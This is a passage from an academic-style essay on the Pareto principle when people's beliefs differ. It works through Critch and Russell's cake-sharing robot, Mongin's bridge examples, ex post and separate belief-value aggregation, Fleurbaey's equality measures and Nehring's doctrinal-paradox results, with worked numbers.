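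Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate the rule with a robot that must divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets a value of 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the policy that uses the colour to decide who gets the cake.

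No robot with fixed weights can give both Alice and Bob an expected 27. If Alice's share of the weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. If her share is above 2/3, she always gets the whole cake, and if it is below 1/3, Bob always does. With equal starting weights, the Pareto optimal robot gives Alice 90 percent of the weight after seeing a red cake and 10 percent after seeing a green one.

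A smaller disagreement might not change what the robot does. If Alice and Bob were each only 60 percent sure of their colour, the bet would be worth 18 to each of them, and they would prefer to split the cake. The weights would still move to 60:40, but not far enough to change the robot's choice.

### What is left for the loser

The fairness of this bargain depends partly on whether one judges it before the observation, when Alice and Bob both think they are getting a good deal, or afterwards, when one of them has no cake.

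*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tested the rule in a simulated grid world where a machine can head for one of two goals. One principal wants it to reach the first goal and believes its moves always succeed. The other wants it to reach the second goal and believes each move fails with probability 0.2.

In a world where moves always succeeded, the machine first headed for the second goal but turned towards the first goal after eight successful moves. By then, the first principal's relative weight had grown by a factor of about 6 (1/0.8⁸). In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. The principal who had considered failure impossible immediately lost all influence, and no later observation could restore it. A principal who had given failure even a small chance would have kept some weight.

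Desai and colleagues also ran 100 simulations from each position to estimate what the losing principal would still expect by their own beliefs. In both worlds, that expectation fell sharply once the machine's behaviour or weights had turned against them. Desai and colleagues note that the losing party may then be tempted to stop cooperating. Critch and Russell likewise say that such contracts could lead to more successful negotiations only if the parties are still willing to honour them after their bets are settled.

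Pareto optimality does not guarantee that the original bargain is fair. Critch points out that a machine that serves only one principal is Pareto optimal, because any change that helps the other would make the first worse off. The principals therefore have to negotiate the starting weights, and each will want at least as much as they could get without an agreement. They may also have an incentive to misreport their beliefs.

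In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch said he doesn't regard the theorem as a recommendation and thinks the process it describes can have many bad outcomes. His aim was to help parties such as rival states agree to share a powerful AI system instead of fighting over it. If they leave any benefit unclaimed, the agreement could be worse for one of them than acting alone. But he warned that a negotiator who cares only about reaching an agreement may exploit differences in belief at the expense of fairness.

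The theorem assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree, but Critch also doubts that this often happens in practice. In his experience, when people seem to disagree in this way, further discussion always uncovers some confusion, miscommunication or difference in information. If the principals choose a policy too early, they could therefore commit themselves to bets that neither would have wanted after a longer conversation.

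### If both bettors cannot be right

The cake example also strengthens Posner and Weyl's objection. Alice and Bob each expect 27 from the bet, or 54 together, but it produces only 30 whatever the colour, while splitting the cake would have produced 40. As with the duel, an observer who weights Alice and Bob equally can reject the bet without choosing between their beliefs. This weakens the argument that nobody has the authority to choose.

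Defenders can answer that the loss appears only when the observer adds Alice's utility to Bob's. This requires comparing one person's gain with another's loss, and the Pareto principle is attractive partly because it needs no such comparisons. Duffie also rejects the demand that a single set of probabilities should justify the trade when the traders' own probabilities differ. He finds the Pareto principle more convincing, though he allows that this may be a matter of taste.

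The disagreement is therefore about what a person's consent can justify. Alice's and Bob's consent is enough if consent matters because it expresses their own judgement of a risk. But if it matters as evidence that they will benefit, their conflicting predictions weaken it, and the observer already knows that one of them will be disappointed.

### Decisions that nobody can opt out of

Respect for people's judgement is a reason to let Ann and Bill bet, but an observer can allow a bet without thinking it better than no bet. The ex ante principle requires the observer to rank the bet higher. This requirement matters little in practice while the observer can stand aside, but much more when the observer is a public body that must decide whether to build a railway.

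Unlike a bet with Ann, which anyone who doubts her forecast can decline, the railway affects everyone in both towns once it is built. If the two mayors supported it because of incompatible forecasts, the residents of one town may have to live with their mayor's mistake. A public body that refuses to build the line is not interfering in a private arrangement. Defenders can still ask whose judgement the body is following if everyone affected wants the line, but the mayors' agreement does not establish that everyone wants it, since residents may not share their mayor's forecast.

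Effects on third parties limit the principle more directly. Duffie sets them aside from the start and accepts that governments have a reason to act if speculation makes the failure of a major financial firm more likely. If a bet harms other people, the bettors' agreement is not unanimity among everyone affected, so the Pareto principle does not tell society what to choose. The same applies to two states that share an AI system. Critch's formula includes only the principals' utilities, so people in other countries count only as far as one of the two states cares about them.

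## Unanimity binds only when the reasons are shared

A public body that decides for everyone should be able to justify its choice. Mongin argues that people's agreement can justify it only if they also agree on their reasons. The difficulty in his examples is that people's reasons conflict, even though each person can rationally defend what they want.

### Three premises

Mongin requires the observer to have reasons for ranking one option above another. He claims that people's preferences between the options are not in themselves such reasons. He allows the observer to draw only on those preferences and on people's reasons for them.

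So any reasons the observer has must come from the individuals. If their reasons conflict, the observer needs a rule for choosing between them, but the last premise does not allow the observer to add one. The observer therefore has no basis for endorsing either the shared preference or its opposite, and the deliberation ends without a verdict.

Mongin defends the premise that preferences are not reasons, which may seem odd because the Pareto principle is usually taken to mean that preferences count. He argues that a preference may be only a taste. Preferring reading to exercise does not by itself give someone a reason to give up exercise or a claim on public money for libraries, and he does not see why this should change if everyone has the same taste. Satisfying a taste usually adds something to a person's welfare, but people also prefer things that are bad for them, as smokers often do.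 A rule that society should choose whatever improves everyone's welfare deserves serious consideration, in his view, but it is not the Pareto principle.

Broome (1991), in *Weighing goods*, objects to the same mixture and calls the Pareto principle "an ill-begotten hybrid". A democratic principle connects people's preferences with what should happen, because the decision belongs to them. Another principle connects what is good for each person with the general good. The Pareto principle connects people's preferences with the general good, and Broome thinks neither of the other two principles supports this. Mongin, by contrast, thinks a principle about preferences could still be defensible if the observer also took people's reasons into account.

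Mongin's argument is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks consent is itself a justification. It is more persuasive to an observer trying to judge which policy is better, because that judgement has to rest on more than people wanting a policy.

### A bridge between two countries

Mongin's main example is a proposed bridge between two countries, L and T. L is poor but peaceful, with old craft traditions and farming that does little harm to the environment. T has grown rich quickly at the expense of its traditions and its environment. An international organisation will pay for the bridge as soon as the people of L agree to it, so they need not consider the cost.

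Some people in L expect the bridge to bring in a great many goods, people and techniques from T. They welcome this because they consider L's way of life backward and hope it will disappear within a generation. The others love that way of life. They think L is too small to interest T's businesses, so they expect the bridge only to make life a little more convenient for the poor.

Everyone wants the bridge, but if the first group is right about its effects, the second group will lose what it most wants to keep. Mongin concludes that the organisation should not use their agreement as a reason to fund the bridge, though it may have other reasons, such as a study of the likely effects on trade.

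### How little disagreement it takes

Cases like this might seem to require an unlucky combination of views. Mongin shows that in Savage's theory they require very little. Suppose two people have different beliefs, and there are two outcomes, c and d, that they rank in opposite ways. Let act a lead to c if some event E happens and to d if it does not, and let act b do the reverse. For a person with probabilities P and utilities u, the difference in expected utility is

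V(a) − V(b) = [2P(E) − 1] × [u(c) − u(d)]

This is positive for someone who prefers c and thinks E more likely than not. It is also positive for someone who prefers d and thinks E less likely than not, because both brackets are then negative. So both people choose a, for opposite reasons.

So far, one person has had to put the probability of E above 1/2 and the other below it. But any difference in beliefs is enough, because Savage's axioms allow us to divide any event into smaller ones. Suppose two mayors put the chance that a new railway will carry mainly freight at 0.60 and 0.55. Both think freight is more likely than not. Someone then spins a fair wheel numbered 1 to 100. Let E be the event that the railway carries mainly freight and the wheel stops at 87 or below. The mayors' probabilities for E are 0.522 and about 0.479, which lie on opposite sides of 1/2.

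Any fraction between about 0.833 and 0.909 would work as well as 0.87, so even this small disagreement produces infinitely many spurious agreements. If both mayors had started below 1/2, we could enlarge the event instead of shrinking it.

The result shows that a theorist who applies the Pareto principle to all acts cannot treat spurious agreement as a rare exception. Such agreement may still be uncommon in politics, because Savage's theory covers every possible way of assigning outcomes to states, including many acts that nobody would propose, and voters are seldom asked about a combination like the railway and the wheel.

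### The cynics and the sentimentalists

Mongin also applies his argument to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone in L knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group, the cynics, wants the old ways to end but would rather the poor stayed as they are, because they might demand more political influence if they were better off. The other group, the sentimentalists, wants to help the poor but would rather keep the old ways.

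Suppose the cynics value the end of tradition at +3 and the comfort of the poor at −1, while the sentimentalists value them at −1 and +3. The bridge is then worth +2 to each group. Mongin still thinks the observer should not endorse it because they agree. He argues that an observer who favours the bridge must do so because they have accepted either the cynics' reasons or the sentimentalists'.

This argument seems to prove too much, because ordinary compromises have the same structure. A trade union might accept a later retirement age in return for longer holidays, with each side disliking the part the other wants. In any sale, both parties would rather keep what they hand over. If agreement counted for nothing whenever the parties' reasons conflicted, an observer could hardly ever treat their acceptance of a bargain as a reason in its favour.

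Mongin could reply that he claims only that agreement alone does not oblige the observer to support these compromises, not that they are wrong. But an observer who adds up utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, will approve the second bridge whatever positive weights they give the two groups, since it is worth +2 to each. This observer uses a rule to combine the two sides' reasons rather than adopting either side's. Mongin's last premise excludes such a rule, and someone who finds the rule reasonable may prefer to give up the premise.

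In the first bridge case, the groups' predictions conflict, and evidence could show that one of them was badly wrong. In the second, both groups get exactly what they expected and are still glad of the bridge. Mongin suspects that economists confine their doubts to cases of uncertainty because they are not used to analysing the reasons behind preferences anywhere else. But the possibility of a factual mistake is a better justification for that limit.

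### Keep the values, replace the beliefs

The ex post school in welfare economics is more selective than Mongin, accepting people's agreement about outcomes but rejecting their agreement about uncertain acts when their beliefs differ. Mongin and Pivato trace the conflict between the two approaches to the economists Ross Starr in 1973 and Peter Hammond in 1981, who anticipated the later impossibility theorem but used stronger assumptions.

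The usual argument for this position is that the ex ante principle requires an observer to defer to people's judgments about facts as well as values, even though the observer can use evidence to dispute their probabilities.

The school therefore applies the ex post criterion, in which the observer builds social utilities from the individuals' utilities but uses the observer's own probabilities. Despite the criterion's name, the observer applies it before anyone knows the outcome. Mongin points out that these writers care about whether beliefs differ, not when the decision takes place. They accept the Pareto principle for uncertain acts too if everyone, including the observer, has the same probabilities.

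We can apply the method to the first bridge with invented numbers. We'll call the two groups the modernisers and the traditionalists, and suppose the bridge will either transform L or change little.

| | Probability of transformation | Value if L is transformed | Value if little changes | Expected value of the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modernisers | 0.8 | +4 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Traditionalists | 0.1 | −8 | +2 | 1.0 |
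| Total | | −4 | +2 | |

Both groups want the bridge. An observer who weights them equally and gives transformation a probability of q expects a total of

−4q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − 6q

and so approves the bridge only if q is below 1/3. An observer who shared the traditionalists' forecast would build it. One who shared the modernisers' forecast would not, although the modernisers themselves want it.

The result therefore depends on q, and Mongin objects that the ex post school does not explain how to choose it. At best, its members advise the observer to use all the relevant information, which Mongin finds reasonable but vague. He also rejects their claim that the observer can save effort by ignoring people's preferences between uncertain acts, because those preferences can reveal what people know.

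The school could answer that forecasts should come from experts on trade or engineering, not from a theory of social choice. This is reasonable but incomplete, because the experts may disagree too, and the observer would then need a way to combine their probabilities.

### Outcomes are never quite final

A deeper objection is that the ex post school relies on a sharp distinction between acts and outcomes. The table lists "L is transformed" as an outcome, but a transformed country could later prosper or decline. Mongin reports that Broome and others find it inconsistent to reject unanimity about acts while accepting it about outcomes that are themselves uncertain, and he considers this a powerful criticism.

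Hild, Jeffrey and Risse (2003), in *Flipping and ex post aggregation*, show that the inconsistency can change the group's decision. When people analyse a problem in more detail, their preferences between the acts should stay the same. But an observer who combines their utilities and beliefs separately may reverse the group's preference, and may keep reversing it as the analysis becomes more detailed.

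The bridge can illustrate this. Suppose the observer always averages the two groups' probabilities and adds up their utilities.

At first, the observer treats "the bridge is built" as a single outcome. It is worth 3.2 to the modernisers and 1.0 to the traditionalists, a total of 4.2, so the observer approves the bridge. The observer then splits that outcome into transformation and little change. The average probability of transformation is 0.45, which gives an expected total of 2 − 6 × 0.45 = −0.7, so the observer rejects the bridge.

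Next, the observer notices that a transformation could either destroy L's crafts or bring them new customers. The modernisers value both outcomes at +4. The traditionalists value the loss of the crafts at −10 and the new customers at +10. They think only 10 percent of transformations would bring new customers, so they still value transformation at −8 overall. The modernisers think 90 percent would.

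| | Modernisers' probability | Traditionalists' probability | Average probability | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation, new customers | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.365 | +14 |
| Transformation, crafts destroyed | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.085 | −6 |
| Little change | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.55 | +2 |

The expected total is now 0.365 × 14 − 0.085 × 6 + 0.55 × 2 = 5.7, so the observer approves the bridge again, even though nobody in L has learned anything or changed their mind.

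The reversals happen because the value people place on an outcome already includes their forecast of what it will lead to. The observer who first accepted the modernisers' 3.2 as a value also accepted their belief that transformation was 80 percent likely. Each finer description moves part of these forecasts out of people's values and into their beliefs, where the observer replaces them with an average.

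According to *Stable Aggregation of Preferences*, this kind of instability affects all ex post rules, including any that are Pareto optimal, with some exceptions. If the group's choice between two options also must not depend on which other options are available, the reversals can continue forever.

The ex ante principle avoids the problem, since both groups want the bridge under all three descriptions. Mongin and Pivato remark that if this principle prevails despite its shortcomings, it will be because there is no genuine ex post alternative.

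An ex post theorist could recommend using the most detailed description available, but the observer still has to stop adding detail somewhere, and that choice may determine the decision. It would be safe to stop once everyone, including the observer, agrees about what each outcome is likely to lead to, because further detail would then leave the totals unchanged. The method is therefore most reliable when the only remaining disagreements are about values.

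### Overriding agreement for the sake of equality

Some ex post theorists would override a unanimous preference even when everyone has the same beliefs, because they care about how unequal the result will be. Suppose a fair coin toss determines what two people get under each of two policies. Under the first policy, both get a utility of 1 on heads and 0 on tails. Under the second, one person gets 1 and the other gets 0, depending on the toss. Each person has an even chance of getting 1 under either policy, so both are indifferent. But they end up equal only under the first policy.

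In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) measures such outcomes by their equally distributed equivalent. This is the utility that would be just as good for society as the actual distribution if everyone had it. One version for two people uses square roots:

e(u₁, u₂) = (½√u₁ + ½√u₂)²

The first policy gives 1 or 0 with equal chances, so society values it at 0.5. Society values the second at (½ × 1 + ½ × 0)² = 0.25 whichever way the coin lands. If everyone received a bonus of 0.05 under the second policy, its value would rise only to about 0.39. Both people would strictly prefer the second policy with the bonus, since each would expect 0.55 instead of 0.5, but society would still choose the first.

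Fleurbaey rejects having the observer add up the square roots, because this would make society more cautious than its members even when they were certain to end up equal. For example, the observer would choose a guaranteed 0.4 for both people over the first policy, although both would rather take the gamble. Fleurbaey's own measure assigns 0.4 to the guaranteed option and 0.5 to the gamble, so it ranks the gamble higher, as they do.

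Fleurbaey's argument for overriding such agreement is easiest to see if the alternative to the second policy is a guaranteed 0.5 for both people. With the bonus, both would prefer the second policy, but only because they don't know how the coin will land. If they knew, the loser would object to getting 0.05 instead of 0.5. An impartial observer doesn't need to know who will lose. The observer already knows that one person will have 1.05 and the other 0.05, and can prefer the guaranteed 0.5 on that basis. Fleurbaey's measure ranks the first policy equal to the guaranteed 0.5, because two people who always end up equal are like one person taking a risk. Society should therefore also prefer the first policy to the second.

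Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, give a medical example. Two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless Teresa, a stranger, treats them, and she can produce only one of two medicines for them both. The first will leave both boys with considerably impaired sight (utility 0.8). The second will give one boy perfect sight (utility 1) and leave the other with a severe impairment (utility 0.65). Each boy has an even chance of getting perfect sight from the second medicine, so it gives each an expected utility of 0.825.

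A guardian who cared only about Adam would choose the second medicine, as would one who cared only about Bill. But Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that if Teresa knew which boy would do badly, she would rightly choose the first medicine for his sake. Since she would do this whichever boy it was, they conclude that she should choose the first medicine now.

The example works only if Teresa gives more priority to the worse-off boy than the square-root measure does. By that measure, the second medicine is worth about 0.816, so she would still choose it over the first.

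Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also discuss the US Preventive Services Task Force's 2009 recommendation against routine breast screening for women aged 40 to 49. The Task Force judged that the expected harms slightly outweighed the expected benefits for each woman, but screening would have greatly helped the few who had undiagnosed cancer. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a doctor advising an individual woman should not recommend something that is bad for her on average. But they argue that public officials must also consider those who end up worst off, and so may have reason to fund better screening with money from services that offer each woman a slightly larger expected benefit.

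### The ex ante reply

Defenders of the ex ante principle can reply that Teresa has a good justification for the second medicine. She could tell each boy that she weighed his chances as his own guardian would have, and chose it for his sake. Nobody is mistaken about the odds, so this agreement does not rest on conflicting beliefs.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that the guardians agree only because they are ignorant, and that one of them would object if they were fully informed. But this argument does not count against the gamble if Adam is the only patient, even though his guardian would know just as little. An ex ante theorist can therefore say that Adam is losing a worthwhile chance only because of how he might compare with Bill. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve would answer that the cases differ because Teresa can tell what she would choose with full information only when there are two patients.

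Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve doubt that respect for autonomy would settle the matter even if Adam and Bill were adults who wanted the gamble. The men's preferences would still be poorly informed, they argue, and autonomy covers only the choices a person has a right to make, while the medicine belongs to Teresa. The second reason is less convincing for a public body, because it spends money on behalf of the people it is overruling.

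An egalitarian might also value the boys' equal chances. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow for this by including the chance in the description of the outcome, so Bill's outcome becomes having poor sight after an even chance of perfect sight. If the equal chances reduce the unfairness of the inequality enough, Teresa may choose the gamble after all.

Fleurbaey raises a harder problem for his approach. Suppose Bob has a utility of 2 whatever happens. Ann can either have 2 as well or toss a coin for 4.2 or 0.2. The gamble gives her an expected utility of 2.2 and does not affect Bob. But under the square-root measure, the social value is about 1.93 with the gamble and 2 without it, so the approach would rule out the gamble. It would permit the gamble if Bob did not exist.

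Fleurbaey notes that in real life only the dead face no risk. Whether the living should take a risk could then depend on how well off past generations were. The observer could leave the dead out of the calculation, but the ranking of the same policies might then change as people died.

Fleurbaey proves that an egalitarian cannot easily avoid this. Suppose society approves any risk that a group shares equally and all its members want, as long as everyone else's utility is certain and unchanged. Suppose it also follows statewise dominance, so it never rejects a policy whose outcome it considers better in every state. Then it must rank policies by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, which leaves no room for aversion to inequality. An egalitarian who keeps statewise dominance must therefore sometimes be willing to overrule Ann even when she alone takes a risk.

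## Combine beliefs and values separately

An observer who overrides a unanimous preference needs other beliefs and values to judge by, and the ex post school says little about where the beliefs should come from. One answer is to take both from the group's members. The group first settles on a common probability for each event and a common scale of values, then chooses the option with the highest expected utility, even if every member would have chosen differently.

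Howard Raiffa favoured this procedure in 1968 for a panel of experts who advise a decision maker on how likely various scenarios are and how desirable their outcomes would be. According to Gilboa and colleagues, he thought the averages were the better guide even when they went against a preference all the experts shared.

Suppose act a yields outcome c if event E happens and outcome c′ otherwise, while act b does the reverse.

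| | Probability of E | Value of c | Value of c′ | Expected from a | Expected from b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Expert 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both experts strongly recommend a, but when their beliefs and values are averaged separately, a and b are equally good. If a drawback reduces the value of a by 0.05, each expert still expects 0.85 from it, while the decision maker expects only 0.45 and chooses b. This is reasonable if the decision maker trusts the experts equally, because someone who thinks E is as likely as not, and who values the two outcomes equally, has no reason to accept that loss by choosing a.

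### The restricted Pareto theorem

Averaging might look like an arbitrary way to combine opinions, but Gilboa and colleagues derived it from a weak version of the Pareto principle. They call an act a lottery if everyone assigns the same probabilities to its possible outcomes. Their restricted Pareto condition requires society to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. They proved that this condition holds exactly when

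P₀ = λ₁P₁ + … + λₙPₙ, where the weights λ₁ to λₙ add up to 1, and

u₀ = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ

Here P₀ and u₀ are society's probabilities and utilities. The two sets of weights are independent, so an observer could give a hydrologist more weight than a mayor on the chance of a flood but not on how bad a flood would be.

The formula for utilities is Harsanyi's. The formula for beliefs is more surprising, because the condition applies only where people agree about probabilities, yet it determines how society forms its beliefs where people disagree.

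The proof assumes that one can divide any event into parts as small as one likes. Lyapunov's theorem then guarantees that people will agree on the probabilities of many events, however much they disagree about others. Suppose everyone gives an event H a probability of 1/2, and society values two outcomes differently. Everyone is indifferent between a bet that gives the first outcome if H happens and the second if it doesn't, and a bet that gives the reverse. Society must therefore be indifferent too, so it must also give H a probability of 1/2.

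Now suppose Ann gives two events, F and G, a probability of 0.8 each, and Bob gives them 0.4 each. Could the observer give F a probability of 0.6 and G only 0.5? Imagine a coin that everyone considers fair. Let H be the event that the coin lands heads and F happens, or that it lands tails and G does not happen. The probabilities of H are

Ann: ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.5

Bob: ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.5

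Observer: ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.55

Since the previous step ruled this out, society's probability for an event can depend only on the individuals' probabilities for that event. Similar mixtures show that the dependence must be linear, and Lyapunov's theorem makes an actual coin unnecessary. Everyone gives a probability of 1 to something that is certain to happen, so the weights must add up to 1. When all the individuals agree on a probability, society therefore agrees with them, so Harsanyi's theorem applies to the lotteries and yields the weighted sum of utilities.

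As in Harsanyi's theorem, a condition that covers only indifference allows negative and zero weights, so an observer could satisfy it by reversing everyone's values or copying a single person. Even the weights on beliefs can be negative. With weights of 1.5 and −0.5, an observer whose two advisers put an event at 0.6 and 0.4 would put it at 0.7, higher than either does. Further conditions can exclude such cases. For example, if society must consider one event at least as likely as another whenever everyone does, the weights on beliefs need not be negative. Gilboa and colleagues point to conditions from Harsanyi and Mongin that make all the weights positive.

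These extra conditions matter for the political lesson Gilboa and colleagues draw. They worry that if combining everyone's preferences were impossible, a president elected by a chance majority might feel excused from representing everyone else. Their theorem removes that excuse, but the president has to take everyone into account only if all the weights are positive.

Billot and Qu (2021), in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, proved that a different condition is equivalent to averaging beliefs and values separately. Their belief-proof Pareto condition limits unanimity to beliefs that society can consider reasonable.

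### What happens when evidence arrives

When a group averages its members' probabilities, its final belief can depend on whether it averages before or after updating on evidence by Bayes' rule. Suppose Raiffa's two experts both see a test result that is three times as likely if E is true as if it is false. Expert 1's odds on E rise from 9:1 to 27:1, a probability of about 96 percent. Expert 2's odds rise from 1:9 to 1:3, or 25 percent. The average is about 61 percent. If the group had averaged first, it would have started at 50 percent and moved to 75 percent after the test.

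Dietrich (2021) proved in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that only one family of rules avoids this while also satisfying a minimal Pareto condition and continuity. These rules still add up values but combine beliefs by geometric averaging. For two equally weighted experts and a single yes-or-no event, the group's odds are the square root of the product of the experts' odds. Before the test, the group's odds are √(9 × 1/9) = 1, or 50 percent. Afterwards they are √(27 × 1/3) = 3, or 75 percent, the same result as updating the group's original belief. However, a geometric average can differ from a probability on which everyone agrees, so the group may violate the restricted Pareto condition.

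Pivato and Tchouante (2024) think one theorem should not settle both how to combine values and how to combine beliefs. They regard the first as an ethical question and the second as a question about evidence, whose answer may vary with the circumstances. In *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, they therefore look for a Pareto condition that leads to Harsanyi's weighted sum without requiring any particular way of combining beliefs.

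They found one in an idea that the mathematician Henri Poincaré used to explain the odds on a roulette wheel. Suppose one engineer expects a river to peak at about 2 metres and another expects about 5 metres. They disagree about the first digit of the exact height, but if their probabilities are spread smoothly over the possible heights, both will think the tenth decimal digit is almost equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. They agree more closely on the chances for each further digit, so a bet on a distant digit is almost a lottery with known chances. Pivato and Tchouante apply the Pareto principle only to preferences between sequences of bets like these. If everyone prefers one sequence in the limit, society must not prefer the other. As long as there is some pair of lotteries that everyone ranks the same way, this condition holds exactly when society's utility is a weighted sum of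 individual utilities with no negative weights.

A separate condition covers beliefs. It applies when acts have the same two possible outcomes and everyone, including society, agrees which outcome is better. If every member prefers one of these acts because they think it more likely to bring the better outcome, society should prefer it too. For people who maximise expected utility, this again makes society's belief a weighted average of theirs, which brings back the updating problem. But a group can accept only the condition on values and combine its members' beliefs in some other way.

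All these proposals assume that each person has an identifiable belief to combine. In an earlier draft, Pivato and Tchouante (2022) note that Duffie and the economist Yves Sprumont rejected separate aggregation partly because state-dependent utility can make it unclear what a person believes. Sprumont instead kept the full ex ante Pareto principle, which meant that social decisions no longer maximise expected utility.

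*Robust Social Planning* (2025) considers a utilitarian planner who suspects that everyone's beliefs are distorted and wants a decision that is robust to this. Such a planner adopts one individual's beliefs instead of averaging everyone's, because the combined belief would change with the policy under consideration. Averaging is possible only if people have different tastes and share some beliefs. Doubting everyone's beliefs is therefore not necessarily a reason to average them.

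### Agreement among people who withhold judgement

The restricted Pareto condition assumes that agreement is genuine when beliefs are the same. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) show that this assumption can fail when beliefs are imprecise. They use Bewley's model, in which a comparison must hold across a person's whole range of probabilities.

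Two politicians, Ann and Bob, are considering a reform. The status quo gives each of them 0. In state A the reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70, and in state B it gives Ann −70 and Bob 30. Both consider any probability of state A from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible, so they have the same beliefs.

If the probability is 0.8, Ann expects 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 from the reform, so she cannot say that the status quo is at least as good. Neither can Bob, who expects 10 if the probability is 0.2. Kurata and Nakamura consider a principle under which society must not judge one option at least as good as another if no individual does. They argue that society should not ignore people's reasons for withholding judgement.

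But the reform's total value is −40 in both states, so an observer who weights Ann and Bob equally should prefer the status quo whatever the observer believes. The principle forbids this. Ann and Bob share the same range of probabilities, but Ann's doubts depend on high probabilities of state A and Bob's on low ones, so they still rely on conflicting beliefs. Kurata and Nakamura prove that if people's values are independent, an observer who follows the principle can give weight to more than one person only if those people share a single precise belief.

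The example shows that people who share a range of beliefs can still have different reasons. This holds even if one objects that Ann and Bob have not agreed on anything, because refusing to endorse the status quo is not the same as wanting the reform.

Kurata and Nakamura therefore limit the principle to cases where people's values do not conflict. Suppose the reform gives both Ann and Bob 30 in state A and −70 in state B, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of A is at least 0.7. Ann considers probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8, and Bob considers those from 0.2 to 0.3, so neither can endorse the reform. An observer who adopted only Ann's 0.8 would endorse it. The revised principle prevents this by requiring the observer to account for every pairing of one of Ann's probabilities with one of Bob's. One such pair is Ann's 0.6 and Bob's 0.3, so the observer must also consider some probability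 from 0.3 to 0.6, which is below the required 0.7.

### Three judges and three reasons

Groups face a similar choice when their members give yes-or-no answers. Suppose a court must set aside a contract if it finds fraud, duress or incapacity.

| | Fraud | Duress | Incapacity | Set the contract aside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge 3 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
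| Majority | No | No | No | Yes by a vote on the result, no by a vote on the reasons |

All three judges would set the contract aside, but a court that votes on each reason and then applies the law must uphold it. Legal theorists call this kind of conflict between votes on reasons and votes on results the doctrinal paradox. In the original version, only a majority of the judges supports the result that the votes on reasons contradict, whereas here all of them do.

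*The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (Nehring, 2005) begins with the opposite case. A defendant owes damages only if there was a duty of care, the defendant was negligent, and the negligence caused the harm. Each of three judges rejects a different one of these claims, so a majority accepts each claim and the panel awards damages that every judge would refuse.

Changing the voting threshold solves the problem in both cases. If any of three reasons is sufficient, the court can accept a reason when at least a third of the judges do. If all three are necessary, it can require more than two thirds of the judges to accept each one. But many decisions are more complicated. Suppose a group of six judges should say yes if at least two of four reasons hold, and its rule counts every judge equally.

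First suppose that all six judges accept one reason, and a different pair accepts each of the other three. Every judge then accepts two reasons and says yes. To agree with them, the group must accept at least one of the three reasons that have only two supporters. This holds whichever three reasons have only two supporters, so for at least two of the four reasons, two supporters must be enough for the group to accept it.

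If three judges accept only the first of those two reasons and the other three accept only the second, every judge says no. But each reason has more than enough support for the group to accept it, so the group says yes. Any set of thresholds will go against the judges in at least one of these cases.

Nehring proved a much more general result. He assumed that the group decides each reason only from its members' views on that reason, follows them when they are unanimous about it, and never rejects a reason because it gains support. If a decision depends on five or more reasons, none of which is necessary or sufficient by itself, only a rule that follows a single member on everything can always respect unanimous conclusions. With fewer reasons, other rules can work, such as majority voting when the decision requires at least two of three reasons.

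Adding a reason that is sufficient by itself allows other rules but can still give one person too much power. Suppose three judges must say yes if A holds, or if at least two of B, C and D do. Judge 1 accepts B and C, Judge 2 accepts B and D, and Judge 3 accepts only A. All three say yes, but B is the only reason that a majority accepts. The group can reach the same conclusion only by accepting A, which Judge 3 alone believes.

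A group could also let its view of one reason depend on its members' views of the others. Nehring considers a rule that chooses the consistent set of judgements whose least popular judgement has the most support. The rule always respects unanimous conclusions but can have strange effects. Suppose that, of seven judges in a negligence case, four think the defendant was negligent and three think there was a duty of care. The panel finds negligence but no duty. Two more judges then decide that there was a duty, so each claim now has a majority, although five judges still oppose damages. To remain consistent, the panel rejects the judgement with the smallest majority and finds that the defendant was not negligent, even though no judge has changed their mind about negligence.

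### Probabilities do not remove the conflict

Nehring also gives an example in which two investors share the profits of a project that will return ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. The project is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 10 percent. One investor gives the events probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, and the other gives them 10 and 90 percent. Each puts the chance of success at 9 percent and wants to decline. But if they average their probabilities for each event, they get 50 percent for each and a 25 percent chance of success, which favours investing. Geometric averaging of their complete beliefs also gives 25 percent.

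Averaging beliefs can therefore mean different things. Under the restricted Pareto theorem, the group would keep the 9 percent on which both investors agree. But it would then give each event a probability of 50 percent and both happening only 9 percent, although both investors think the events are independent.

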